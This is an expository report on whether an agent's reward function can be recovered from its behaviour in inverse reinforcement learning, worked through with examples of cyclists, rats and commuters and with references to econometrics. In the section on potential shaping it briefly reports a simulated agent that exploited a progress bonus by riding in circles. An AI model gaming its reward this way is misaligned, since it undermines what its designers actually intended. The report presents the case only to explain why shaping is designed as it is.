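# Identifying an agent's reward function from its behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

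## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goals of an agent, such as a commuter, a laboratory rat, a firm or a robot, from its behaviour. An observer assumes that the agent's actions serve some end and tries to express that end as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each combination of situation and action. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies the reward function and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much total reward as it can. The problem is called inverse because it starts with the behaviour and works back to the reward function.

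### The parts of the model

A woman who cycles to work each morning can take the main road, which is quick but unpleasant, or a river path, which is slower but quieter. Her position at any moment is a *state*, and turning onto a route is an *action*. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with some probability, since a red light may hold her where she is. The states, actions and these probabilities make up the *environment*, which does not include what is good or bad for her. Her *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, she might take the river path every day, or on nine days out of ten.

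What is good or bad for her enters through the *reward function*. Suppose that each five-minute stretch of main road counts −3, each stretch of river path −1, and arriving at work +10. Later rewards weigh less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away keeps 90 percent of its weight and a reward two steps away 81 percent. In the standard model the agent chooses the policy that makes the expected value of the discounted sum

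$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

as large as possible, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$ and $r$ is the reward function.

Suppose the main road takes two stretches, the river path takes four, and nothing delays her. The main road is then worth −3 − 2.7 + 8.1 = 2.4 and the river path is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73 + 6.56 = 3.12, so she takes the river. The *value function* gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onward. At her front door, given that she rides by the river, its value is 3.12.

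The ordinary, forward problem is to compute the best policy from the environment, the discount factor and the reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the inverse problem in its most basic form: given a known environment and a policy that is optimal in it, can an observer deduce the reward function? Behaviour is evidence about a reward only if something connects the two, and in the basic version that connection is the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Real agents make mistakes and hold false beliefs, and much of the theory deals with what an observer can still infer when they do.

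### What "reward" means

The reward here is a quantity in a model of choice. It need not be pleasure, money or neural activity, and the cyclist need never have thought of a number. Attributing the reward function above to her means claiming that she chooses as someone maximising that sum would. Amin and Singh count two reward functions as equivalent when they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, so it makes no difference whether the numbers stand for dollars or cents. On this reading, a reward function summarises how an agent would choose across many circumstances, most of which the observer never sees.

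"Reward" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. The designers of a chess-learning program give it an actual signal, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, whereas an observer of the cyclist has no signal to read. Neuroscientists often use the word for something that happens in the animal, and they separate "wanting" an outcome (its motivational pull) from "liking" it (the pleasure it gives). A reward function that fits an animal's choices is a claim only about those choices, and it takes other evidence to show whether some part of the brain computes anything like that function.

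### Identification and estimation

An observer who has watched the cyclist for a week may not have seen enough to know her policy. This is a problem of *estimation*, and watching her on more mornings will solve it. *Identification* concerns what the observer still couldn't determine after watching forever. Suppose a neighbour dislikes the main road just as much but enjoys the river, with a reward of +1 per stretch where the first cyclist has −1. Both take the river path every morning, so no amount of watching would let the observer tell their rewards apart.

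*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the two problems can be separated. To estimate a policy, an observer counts how often the agent takes a given action in a given state and divides by the number of visits to that state. As the record grows, this fraction converges on the true probability, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state. The observer can estimate the environment's transition probabilities in the same way, by counting which states follow each action, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An agent that always takes its single best action does not do this. For example, an observer cannot learn how long the main road takes by watching a cyclist who never uses it, and has to get that information from another source.

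Once the policy has been estimated from counts of the agent's actions, Cao and colleagues treat it and the environment as given and ask which reward functions could explain the policy. This step is mathematical and has no sampling error. For the agents they study, more than one reward function fits, even when the observer knows the policy perfectly.

Economists ask the same question a little more broadly. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the forward problem as a mapping from the discount factor, the reward function and the agent's beliefs about how the environment moves to a policy. The identification problem is whether this mapping is invertible, so that only one combination of the three could have produced the policy. The reward is therefore one of three unknowns, and a claim that it is identified usually depends on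 fixing the other two first. A common way to fix the beliefs is to assume that the agent's expectations match the true probabilities, which an observer can estimate from data.

This report is about identification. Estimation has a large separate literature, much of it on computing answers when the number of states is huge, but more computing power or a larger sample doesn't help an observer choose between two reward functions that produce the same behaviour.

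### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Someone who wants a task done under the same conditions in which an expert did it can copy the expert's behaviour without recovering the true reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presented an algorithm that learns from an expert's demonstrations and performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

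A copied policy or a wrongly inferred reward function can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose repairs close part of the river path and a diversion doubles it to eight stretches. A copy of the first cyclist's policy still turns towards the river. An observer who knows her reward function can redo the sum, get −1.39 for the river and 2.4 for the main road, and predict that she will switch to the road. Her neighbour will not switch, because at +1 a stretch the river route is worth exactly 10 both before and after the diversion. An observer who had attributed the neighbour's reward function to the first cyclist would therefore have explained her route on every past morning, but would wrongly predict that she will keep taking the river path.

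In economics this point is called the Lucas critique, after an argument Robert Lucas published in 1976, which Cao and colleagues use to motivate their work. An econometric model fitted to past data is largely a summary of people's decision rules, which are good responses to the circumstances of the time, including taxes and regulations. If the government changes a regulation, the decision rules change too, and the fitted model becomes inaccurate just when the government most needs a forecast. Cao and colleagues conclude that in many applications the observer needs to find the specific rewards that the agents face, rather than just some pattern of rewards that matches the observed policy.

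Rawat and Rust use the example of the Danish car market, drawn from work that Gillingham and colleagues published in 2022. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data hardly show how drivers would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same owners would do under other rates. They calculated that lowering the tax on new cars and increasing the tax on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The forecast concerns a tax regime nobody had observed, and it can be no better than the estimated preferences behind it. If the tax had varied more over the years, a statistical summary of how buyers reacted might have answered some of the same questions,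 though it could not have shown who would be better off.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a four-legged robot known as the ant. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a controller they had trained to imitate demonstrations failed completely. A second method tries to separate the reward from the mechanics of the body used in the demonstrations, and an agent could use the reward learned this way to develop a new, crawling gait. This method is guaranteed to find the right reward only under restrictive conditions.

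Ramachandran and Amir point out that the reward can also be the goal in itself, rather than a means of prediction, as when someone wants to learn a person's preferences. Amin and Singh mention an experimental psychologist who wants to understand what motivates a mouse, and a marketer who wants to know what visitors to a website value. A perfect imitation of the behaviour would be useless to any of these people, because they can already observe the behaviour itself.

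A recovered reward function can be useful at large scale even when nobody can check it against the true one. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of the method, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a function of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes it recommended improved on earlier ones by 16 to 24 percent on a measure of global route quality. This is good evidence that the function is useful for recommending routes, but much weaker evidence that it captures how travellers trade off traffic, hills and scenery, because a different function might have recommended the same routes.

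### Where the problem came from

Kalman (1964) posed the inverse problem for automatic control in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, before the name "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. A control law is a rule that turns measurements of a system into adjustments of it, much as a policy turns states into actions. A performance index is a formula that scores the result. Engineers normally started from the index and derived the law. Kalman started from the law and looked for *all* the indices for which it would be optimal, so he expected a set of answers from the outset.

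Kalman solved the inverse problem of optimal control only for linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable, fully measurable states and quadratic losses. He proved that a stable control law is optimal for some such loss if and only if the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. In practical terms, feedback must reduce the effect of variations in the system's components. Some control laws fail this test, so no quadratic loss makes them optimal.

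Psychologists soon applied this method to people controlling machines. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) asked what criteria a human operator would be optimising if the operator performed optimally. With a free choice of loss function, any control system counts as optimal, even an unstable one, so they adopted Kalman's restrictions and also required stability. They applied the technique to existing mathematical models of human operators, with inconclusive results. Some of the models did not fit the theory, but certain trends in the data were consistent with the idea that operators optimise.

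Economists came to the problem through utility, their term for what an agent is trying to get. Cao and colleagues trace this line to Keeney and Raiffa, who in 1976 dealt with choices whose outcomes are immediate, and to Sargent, who in 1978 inferred wages from how demand for labour changed over time. Rawat and Rust's survey places the decisive step in 1987, when Rust himself extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices to sequences of choices in which each affects what is possible later. Economists and machine-learning researchers worked independently for a long time but arrived at much the same formulas.

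In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to find the reward function that a natural system such as an animal optimises, and to help a machine learn a skill from someone who already has it. Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and the third uses a finite set of observed trajectories. In all three cases, they found that the observed policy was optimal for a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy.

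## Why do many rewards explain the same optimal behaviour?

The simplest agent to study is an optimal one, which in every state takes an action that maximises its expected discounted reward. As before, the observer knows the whole policy and the whole environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* reported that many reward functions fit the policy of such an agent, and most of the reasons are easy to check by hand.

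### Rewards that fit for trivial reasons

Suppose every action in every state pays 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy then earns a total of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. A reward of 0 everywhere has the same effect, so the observer can always trivially explain the cyclist's river route by supposing that she cares about nothing.

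Observing an agent in other environments would not rule out the possibility that its reward is constant. Amin and Singh point out that an agent with a constant reward is indifferent, so it may behave in any way in any environment. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would therefore have to misjudge some agents with real preferences. For this reason, Amin and Singh require an algorithm to find the reward function only when it is not constant, and let it return anything when it is.

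Multiplying every reward by a positive number α and then adding a constant c also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. A policy that was worth x is now worth αx + c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Amin and Singh give the example of four states with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, which lead to the same choices as rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

The constant has to apply at every step, including those after the cyclist reaches work. If the observer subtracts 2 from the reward for each stretch of road and path but changes nothing from arrival onwards, the value of the main road falls from 2.4 to −1.4 and that of the river path from 3.12 to −3.76. She should now take the road, because the deduction applies more times on the longer route.

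An observer can also build a reward function from the behaviour itself, by giving a reward of 1 when the agent takes its usual action in a state and 0 otherwise. The usual policy then earns 1 at every step, the most any policy could earn, so it is optimal even if it looks foolish. Cao and colleagues mention this case and allow the rewards for usual actions to be any positive numbers, but in general these rewards need to be equal across states. For example, suppose an agent always stays in whichever of two rooms it is in. If staying earned 1 in the first room and 100 in the second, an optimal agent with γ = 0.9 would leave the first room at once.

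This reward function amounts to the claim that the cyclist likes doing what she does, so it fits her choices on every past morning. But an observer who relied on it after the repairs to the river path would wrongly predict that she still turns towards the river, as would an observer who relied on a copy of her policy.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell ruled out payments for particular actions by letting the reward depend only on the state. The reward function is then a list R with one number per state. To keep the notation short, let $a_1$ stand for whatever action the agent takes in each state. The policy "always take $a_1$" is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

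$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $P_a$ is a table with one row and one column per state. Each state's row gives the probability of moving from that state to each state when the agent takes action $a$. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged.

In the formula, the product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value function $V$ of an agent that always takes $a_1$. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the next state, or $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Solving this equation for $V$ gives the product. The inverse exists when $\gamma$ is below 1 and equals the sum $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$. Its entries are the expected number of visits to each state from each starting state, with later visits discounted.

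Multiplying $V$ by $P_{a_1}$ gives the average value of the next state if the agent takes $a_1$, and multiplying by $P_a$ gives the same average for action $a$. The difference, multiplied by $\gamma$, is what the agent would lose by taking $a$ once and then returning to $a_1$. The current state's reward cancels because it does not depend on the action, and $\gamma$ cannot change the sign. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy would help in any state. This is enough for optimality because if no single departure helps, no series of departures does.

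Suppose a rat lives in a box with three chambers, left, middle and right. It can go from any chamber to any other or stay where it is, and it always goes to the right-hand chamber and stays there. There are three states and two unused actions in each, which makes six inequalities, but when the observer works them out they reduce to two:

$$R_{\text{right}} \ge R_{\text{left}}, \qquad R_{\text{right}} \ge R_{\text{middle}}.$$

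The rewards (0, 0.9, 1), listed for the left, middle and right chambers, fit the rat's behaviour, and so do (0.9, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (5, 5, 5). The observer has learned that no chamber is better than the right-hand one, but not how the other two compare. If the experimenter closes the right-hand chamber, a rat with the rewards (0, 0.9, 1) will go to the middle and a rat with (0.9, 0, 1) will go to the left.

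The solutions always form a cone, a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. Multiplying both sides of the inequalities by a positive number keeps them true, and R = 0 satisfies them because 0 ≥ 0. The cone also contains every constant reward, because a constant reward gives all states the same value, which makes the averages being compared equal. Amin and Singh add a highest and a lowest permitted reward, which cuts the cone down to a bounded solid with flat faces, but this solid still contains infinitely many reward functions.

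The zero reward fits because the condition allows ties. An observer could require $a_1$ to be strictly better than every alternative, which would exclude all constant rewards, but (0, 0, 0.001) would still fit the rat's behaviour. If the true reward satisfies all these strict inequalities by some margin, the observer can also change each state's reward slightly, independently of the others, and the result will still fit. An agent that always takes its best action shows which action is best, but not how much better it is.

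### Potential shaping

Much larger changes to the reward can leave behaviour unchanged if the reward can also depend on the next state. The main result comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a paper on training machines, though Ng and Russell, who co-wrote it, also worked on inferring goals. A program that receives a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers add bonuses for progress. This is called reward shaping. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper describe how Randløv and Alstrøm taught a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

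Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer picks any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns, on top of the original reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving to a state of higher potential usually brings a bonus, and moving back takes it away again, so riding in circles gains nothing.

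The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, discounting each by the number of steps before it arrives:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels against $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ after $T$ steps. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, and the total becomes $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent does not choose its starting state, so the return of every possible future from that state changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. This argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment.

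Suppose a commuter can be in one of three states: home, a café or the office. From home, she can ride to the café, ride straight to the office or stay where she is. From the café, she goes to the office, where she stays and receives a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 4 at home, 10 at the café and 0 at the office.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
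|---|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 | 6 |
| Café to office | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −5 |
| Home to office | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 | −0.4 |

With the original rewards, going by the café is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the direct ride 5 and staying at home for ever 0. With the new rewards, these values become 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, 1 and −4. Each drops by 4, the potential of her home, so their order is unchanged and she still stops at the café. But the original rewards suggest that she mildly enjoys the café and is glad to get to work, while the new ones suggest that she loves the café and hates leaving it for the office.

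Klassen also notes that if the potential is the agent's own value function, every state has a value of zero under the new rewards. In the example, the potentials are then 5.5 for home, 5 for the café and 0 for the office. Riding to the café now gives a reward of 1 + 4.5 − 5.5 = 0, going on to the office also gives 0, and the direct ride gives −0.5. A commuter with these rewards who considered only her next move would have no reason to depart from the route of the original commuter, who plans the whole journey. An observer can't tell from the route whether the commuter values a move in itself or only for what it leads to.

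### Every environment, or only this one

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping and multiplying by a positive number are the only changes to the reward that are safe in every environment. For any other change, there is some environment in which the altered reward leads to a policy that is suboptimal under the original one. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, strengthened this result for added rewards. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition when certain moves are known to be impossible and the added reward need only be safe in environments that respect those limits. This holds provided that, wherever two next states are possible, some environment within the limits lets the agent choose between them.

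This is consistent with another theorem of Amin and Singh, which says that two state-only rewards produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment only if they differ by a positive factor and a constant. A shaping term depends on the next state as well as the current one. If any state may follow any other, the term is independent of the next state only when all states have the same potential, which makes the term a constant.

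An observer who has watched one policy in one environment faces a larger set of candidates. Researchers call it the *feasible set*, which *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes as all the objectives that the agent may be optimising. Metelli and colleagues gave an explicit formula for it in 2021, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapted the formula to tasks with a fixed number of steps. For tasks without an end, a reward function fits the observed policy exactly when it has the form

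$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - A(s,a).$$

The observer may choose any numbers for $V$, which is then the agent's value function. The penalty $A(s,a)$ is zero for the actions the agent takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The terms in $V$ are a potential shaping of the zero reward, and the penalties make the set of rewards larger than shaping alone would.

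If an agent takes a single action in each state, and there are $n$ states and $k$ actions, the free choices are the $n$ numbers in $V$ and the $n(k-1)$ penalties, for a total of $nk$. A reward function that depends on state and action also consists of $nk$ numbers. So knowing the policy perfectly rules out many reward functions but doesn't determine any of those numbers.

The penalties matter when circumstances change. If we replace the 5 for riding straight to the office with −50 in the commuter's original rewards, the altered rewards still fit her behaviour, because she never takes that ride. But if the café closes, she will ride straight to work, since her true rewards are 5 for the direct ride and 0 for staying at home. An observer who believed the −50 would expect her to stay at home. An observer who believed the shaped rewards in the table would correctly expect her to ride to work,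 because those rewards are 1 for the direct ride and −4 for staying at home, which is still a gap of 5.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) describe the set of rewards that explain optimal behaviour in one environment in much the same way, and confirm that potential shaping accounts for only part of it. They assume that an agent with several equally good actions uses all of them. A constant reward makes every action equally good, so under this assumption it cannot explain an agent that always picks the same one.

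Letting the reward depend on the next state adds another source of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to each of two states half the time. Rewards of 0 and 10 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, and only the average affects the agent's choice. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to the first state, the action earns a reward of 0 under the first version and 5 under the second.

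### Choosing one reward from the set

Ng and Russell wanted their algorithms to return a single reward function, so they added a rule for choosing one. Their rule prefers the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. For each state the observer computes how much the agent would lose by switching to the next-best action, adds these losses up over all states, and looks for the R that makes the total as large as possible:

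$$\max_R \; \sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$, and R must also satisfy the optimality condition. This is the *maximum-margin* approach. As it stands the problem has no finite answer, because doubling R doubles the total. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) set out the two additions that make it usable. One is a limit on the size of each reward. The other is a penalty, with a weight λ, on the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours a reward function that is zero in most states. A computer can solve the result quickly by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

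In the example of the rat in three chambers, the loss from switching from any chamber is the reward on the right minus the larger of the other two rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and λ is below 1.5, the rule selects (−1, −1, 1) for the left, middle and right chambers. It selects these values whether the rat's true rewards are (0, 0.9, 1) or (0.9, 0, 1), because both produce the same policy. An observer who took this answer literally would conclude that the rat is indifferent between the left and middle chambers, but its behaviour gives no evidence of that. For the same behaviour, the answer changes to (0, 0, 1) when λ is between 1.5 and 3, and to zero everywhere when λ is above 3.

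The preferences for large margins and for few non-zero entries are both assumptions about the agent, and the observed policy can't test them because every reward in the feasible set fits it equally well. A consistent choice may mean that the alternatives are much worse, but the commuter in the example prefers the café by a margin of only 0.5 and would go there just as reliably if the margin were 50. A reward with few non-zero entries is easier to understand and may be right for a task with one clear goal. But a cyclist who dislikes traffic dislikes it on every stretch of road, and a rule that favours zeros doesn't account for this.

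More recent researchers still need such a rule. Because rewards that agree on past behaviour may lead to different policies in a new setting, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, propose a criterion that selects a kind of average of the candidates. This may be a sensible way to act under ignorance, but the average need not be close to the truth. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how much this matters depends on whether the observer wants to imitate the agent or understand its motives.

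Abbeel and Ng instead aimed to imitate the agent by matching features. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the weights $w$ are unknown. For the cyclist, the features might be "on the main road", "on the river path" and "arriving at work". The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ contains the discounted total of each feature under that policy. For the river route, these totals are 0 for the main road, 3.44 for the river path and 0.66 for arrival. Any policy with the same totals is worth 3.12 to the first cyclist, who gives the river path a weight of −1, and 10 to her neighbour, who gives it a weight of +1.

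A learner that matches the expert's feature counts does as well as the expert, whatever weights the expert's reward gives those features. Because this holds for any weights, a successful match is no evidence that the learner has found the expert's. Feature counts need not determine the policy either, since several policies can produce the same counts. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by choosing the most random behaviour that matches the counts. Their work led researchers towards soft-optimal agents, which take better actions more often but none with certainty.

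## What do noisy choices reveal about the reward?

As van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Ziebart and colleagues' rule of choosing the most random behaviour that fits the data is equivalent to a model in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such an agent is *soft-optimal*. It makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, so its mistakes provide information about the reward that an optimal agent's behaviour never does.

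### How a soft-optimal agent chooses

The usual measure of randomness is entropy. If an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, its entropy there is

$$H(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero for an agent that always takes the same action and largest for one that takes all its actions equally often. With two actions the maximum is 0.693. A soft-optimal agent maximises the expected value of

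$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[ r(s_t, a_t) + \lambda H(s_t) \big].$$

The number λ is the *temperature*. It determines how much reward the agent will give up for the sake of randomness.

To find the agent's policy, let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ now and acting soft-optimally afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where the value function $V$ includes future bonuses. In state $s$ the agent picks the probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise $\sum_a p(a)\,[Q(s,a) - \lambda \log p(a)]$. At the best mixture, the agent gains nothing by moving a little probability from one action to another. This requires $Q(s,a) - \lambda \log p(a)$ to be the same number for every action. The agent is maximising a weighted average of that number, so the number itself is $V(s)$, and therefore

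$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this gives the choice rule and the value together:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}.$$

The agent takes every action with some positive probability. A higher temperature λ makes the probabilities more equal, and as λ falls towards zero the agent's behaviour approaches that of an ordinary optimal agent.

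### From frequencies to differences in value

Taking the difference between two actions in the same state removes $V(s)$:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

Suppose the cyclist's only choice is at her front door and her temperature is 1. The river path is worth 3.12 to her and the main road 2.4, so she takes the river path on about 67 percent of mornings, which is $e^{0.72} \approx 2.1$ times as often as the road. Her neighbour, who enjoys the river, values the two routes at 10 and 2.4 and takes the main road about one morning in 2,000. The observer can now tell the two cyclists apart by counting the mornings each takes the main road, although estimating the neighbour's frequency well would take years.

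Noisy choices also reveal more about the reward of the rat in three chambers. With γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a rat with rewards of (0, 0.9, 1) for the left, middle and right chambers goes left 18 percent of the time, to the middle 39 percent and right 43 percent. A rat with rewards of (0.9, 0, 1) goes left 39 percent of the time and to the middle 18 percent. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the chamber, these frequencies show how the rewards of the left and middle chambers compare.

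### What remains open

The frequencies reveal differences in $Q$, which combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of what comes next. Cao and colleagues proved exactly how much this leaves undetermined. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then there is exactly one reward function for which π is soft-optimal and $v$ is the value function:

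$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s).$$

To check that this reward works, we take $v$ as the value function, which gives $Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Putting this into the formula for the value gives $\lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{v(s)/\lambda}$. This equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities add up to 1, so $v$ is consistent with $f$.

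The reward $f$ is consistent with no value function other than $v$. Suppose the true value function exceeded $v$ somewhere, and let $D > 0$ be the largest excess. The immediate reward is the same either way, so any excess in a state must come from the states that follow, where it is at most $D$ and is discounted by γ. The excess would then be at most γ$D$ in every state, which contradicts its reaching $D$ in one of them. The same argument rules out a shortfall. Since $v$ is the value function, the choice rule returns π. The reward is unique because solving the choice rule for the reward gives the formula for $f$.

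With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy gives only $k - 1$ independent numbers per state, since the last probability follows from the others. This leaves $nk - n(k-1) = n$ free numbers, the values $v(s)$. Shifting all of them equally only adds a constant to every reward, so there are $n - 1$ remaining degrees of freedom that change the reward by more than a constant.

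For an optimal agent, all $nk$ numbers were free, because the penalty on each unused action could be any non-negative number. For a soft-optimal agent, the penalty is $-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which the observer can calculate. The observer can therefore rule out the reward of −50 for riding straight to the office, which fitted the optimal commuter's behaviour. At a temperature of 1, a commuter with the true rewards stops at the café only 1.65 times as often as she rides straight to work, while a commuter with the −50 reward would almost never ride straight there. The remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

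Cao and colleagues also demonstrated the problem numerically. They generated a random task with ten states and five actions, computed the soft-optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.95, and searched for a reward that reproduced it, from six random starting points. Each search found a reward whose policy matched almost perfectly, but none recovered the true reward. Sampling error was not the cause, since the search used the exact policy and transition probabilities.

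### Two rooms and three rewards

An agent moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay or switch, and the move always succeeds. The discount factor is 0.5 and the temperature is 1. From either room, the agent ends up in B with probability 0.8.

The logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 are −0.223 and −1.609. Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward of −1.609 + 0.5$v$(A) for staying in A. Setting this to zero uses up the free constant and makes $v$(A) equal to 3.219. The other three rewards then depend on a single unknown, $v$(B):

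- switching from A to B pays 2.996 − 0.5$v$(B);
- staying in B pays −0.223 + 0.5$v$(B);
- switching from B to A pays $v$(B) − 3.219.

Any value of $v$(B) reproduces the behaviour. If the observer believes that the reward depends only on the current room, both moves from A must have the same reward, so $v$(B) = 5.992, and the reward for being in B is 2.773 higher than for being in A. If the observer believes instead that the reward depends only on the room the agent arrives in, both moves into A must have the same reward, so $v$(B) = 3.219, and the reward for arriving in B is 1.386 higher than for arriving in A. If staying has zero reward in both rooms, $v$(B) = 0.446, and the reward is 2.773 for switching to B and −2.773 for switching to A.

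| Move | Probability | Room reward | Arrival reward | Switching reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 0.8 | 0 | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| Stay in B | 0.8 | 2.773 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Switch from B to A | 0.2 | 2.773 | 0 | −2.773 |

These rewards describe different motives. An agent with the room reward likes being in B, while one with the switching reward gets nothing from being in either room but likes entering B and dislikes leaving it. The agents would also behave differently if the experimenter announced that the next move was the last. An agent in A with the room reward would then have no reason to prefer either move and would switch half the time. It would switch 80 percent of the time with the arrival reward and 94 percent with the switching reward.

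### The same result in econometrics

Economists reached this result from a different explanation of noisy behaviour. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, the agent always takes the action that is best for it at that moment, but the observer sees only some of what the agent sees. The cyclist may take the road because she has a letter to post, which the observer doesn't know. A deterministic policy can therefore look random to the observer, as Rawat and Rust describe.

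The standard model adds a hidden shock to the value of each action. The shocks are independent across actions and periods, and each follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Multiplying these probabilities for all the actions gives the probability that every total $Q(s,a)$ + shock is below $x$:

$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x - Q(s,a))}\big) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-x} \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

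The best total therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. This shift is the value of a soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 1. A further integration shows that action $a$ is the best with probability $e^{Q(s,a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$, which is the soft-optimal choice rule. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) then shows that if the shocks average zero, the two models have the same values and policy for the same reward, so they give the same probability to every sequence of states and actions.

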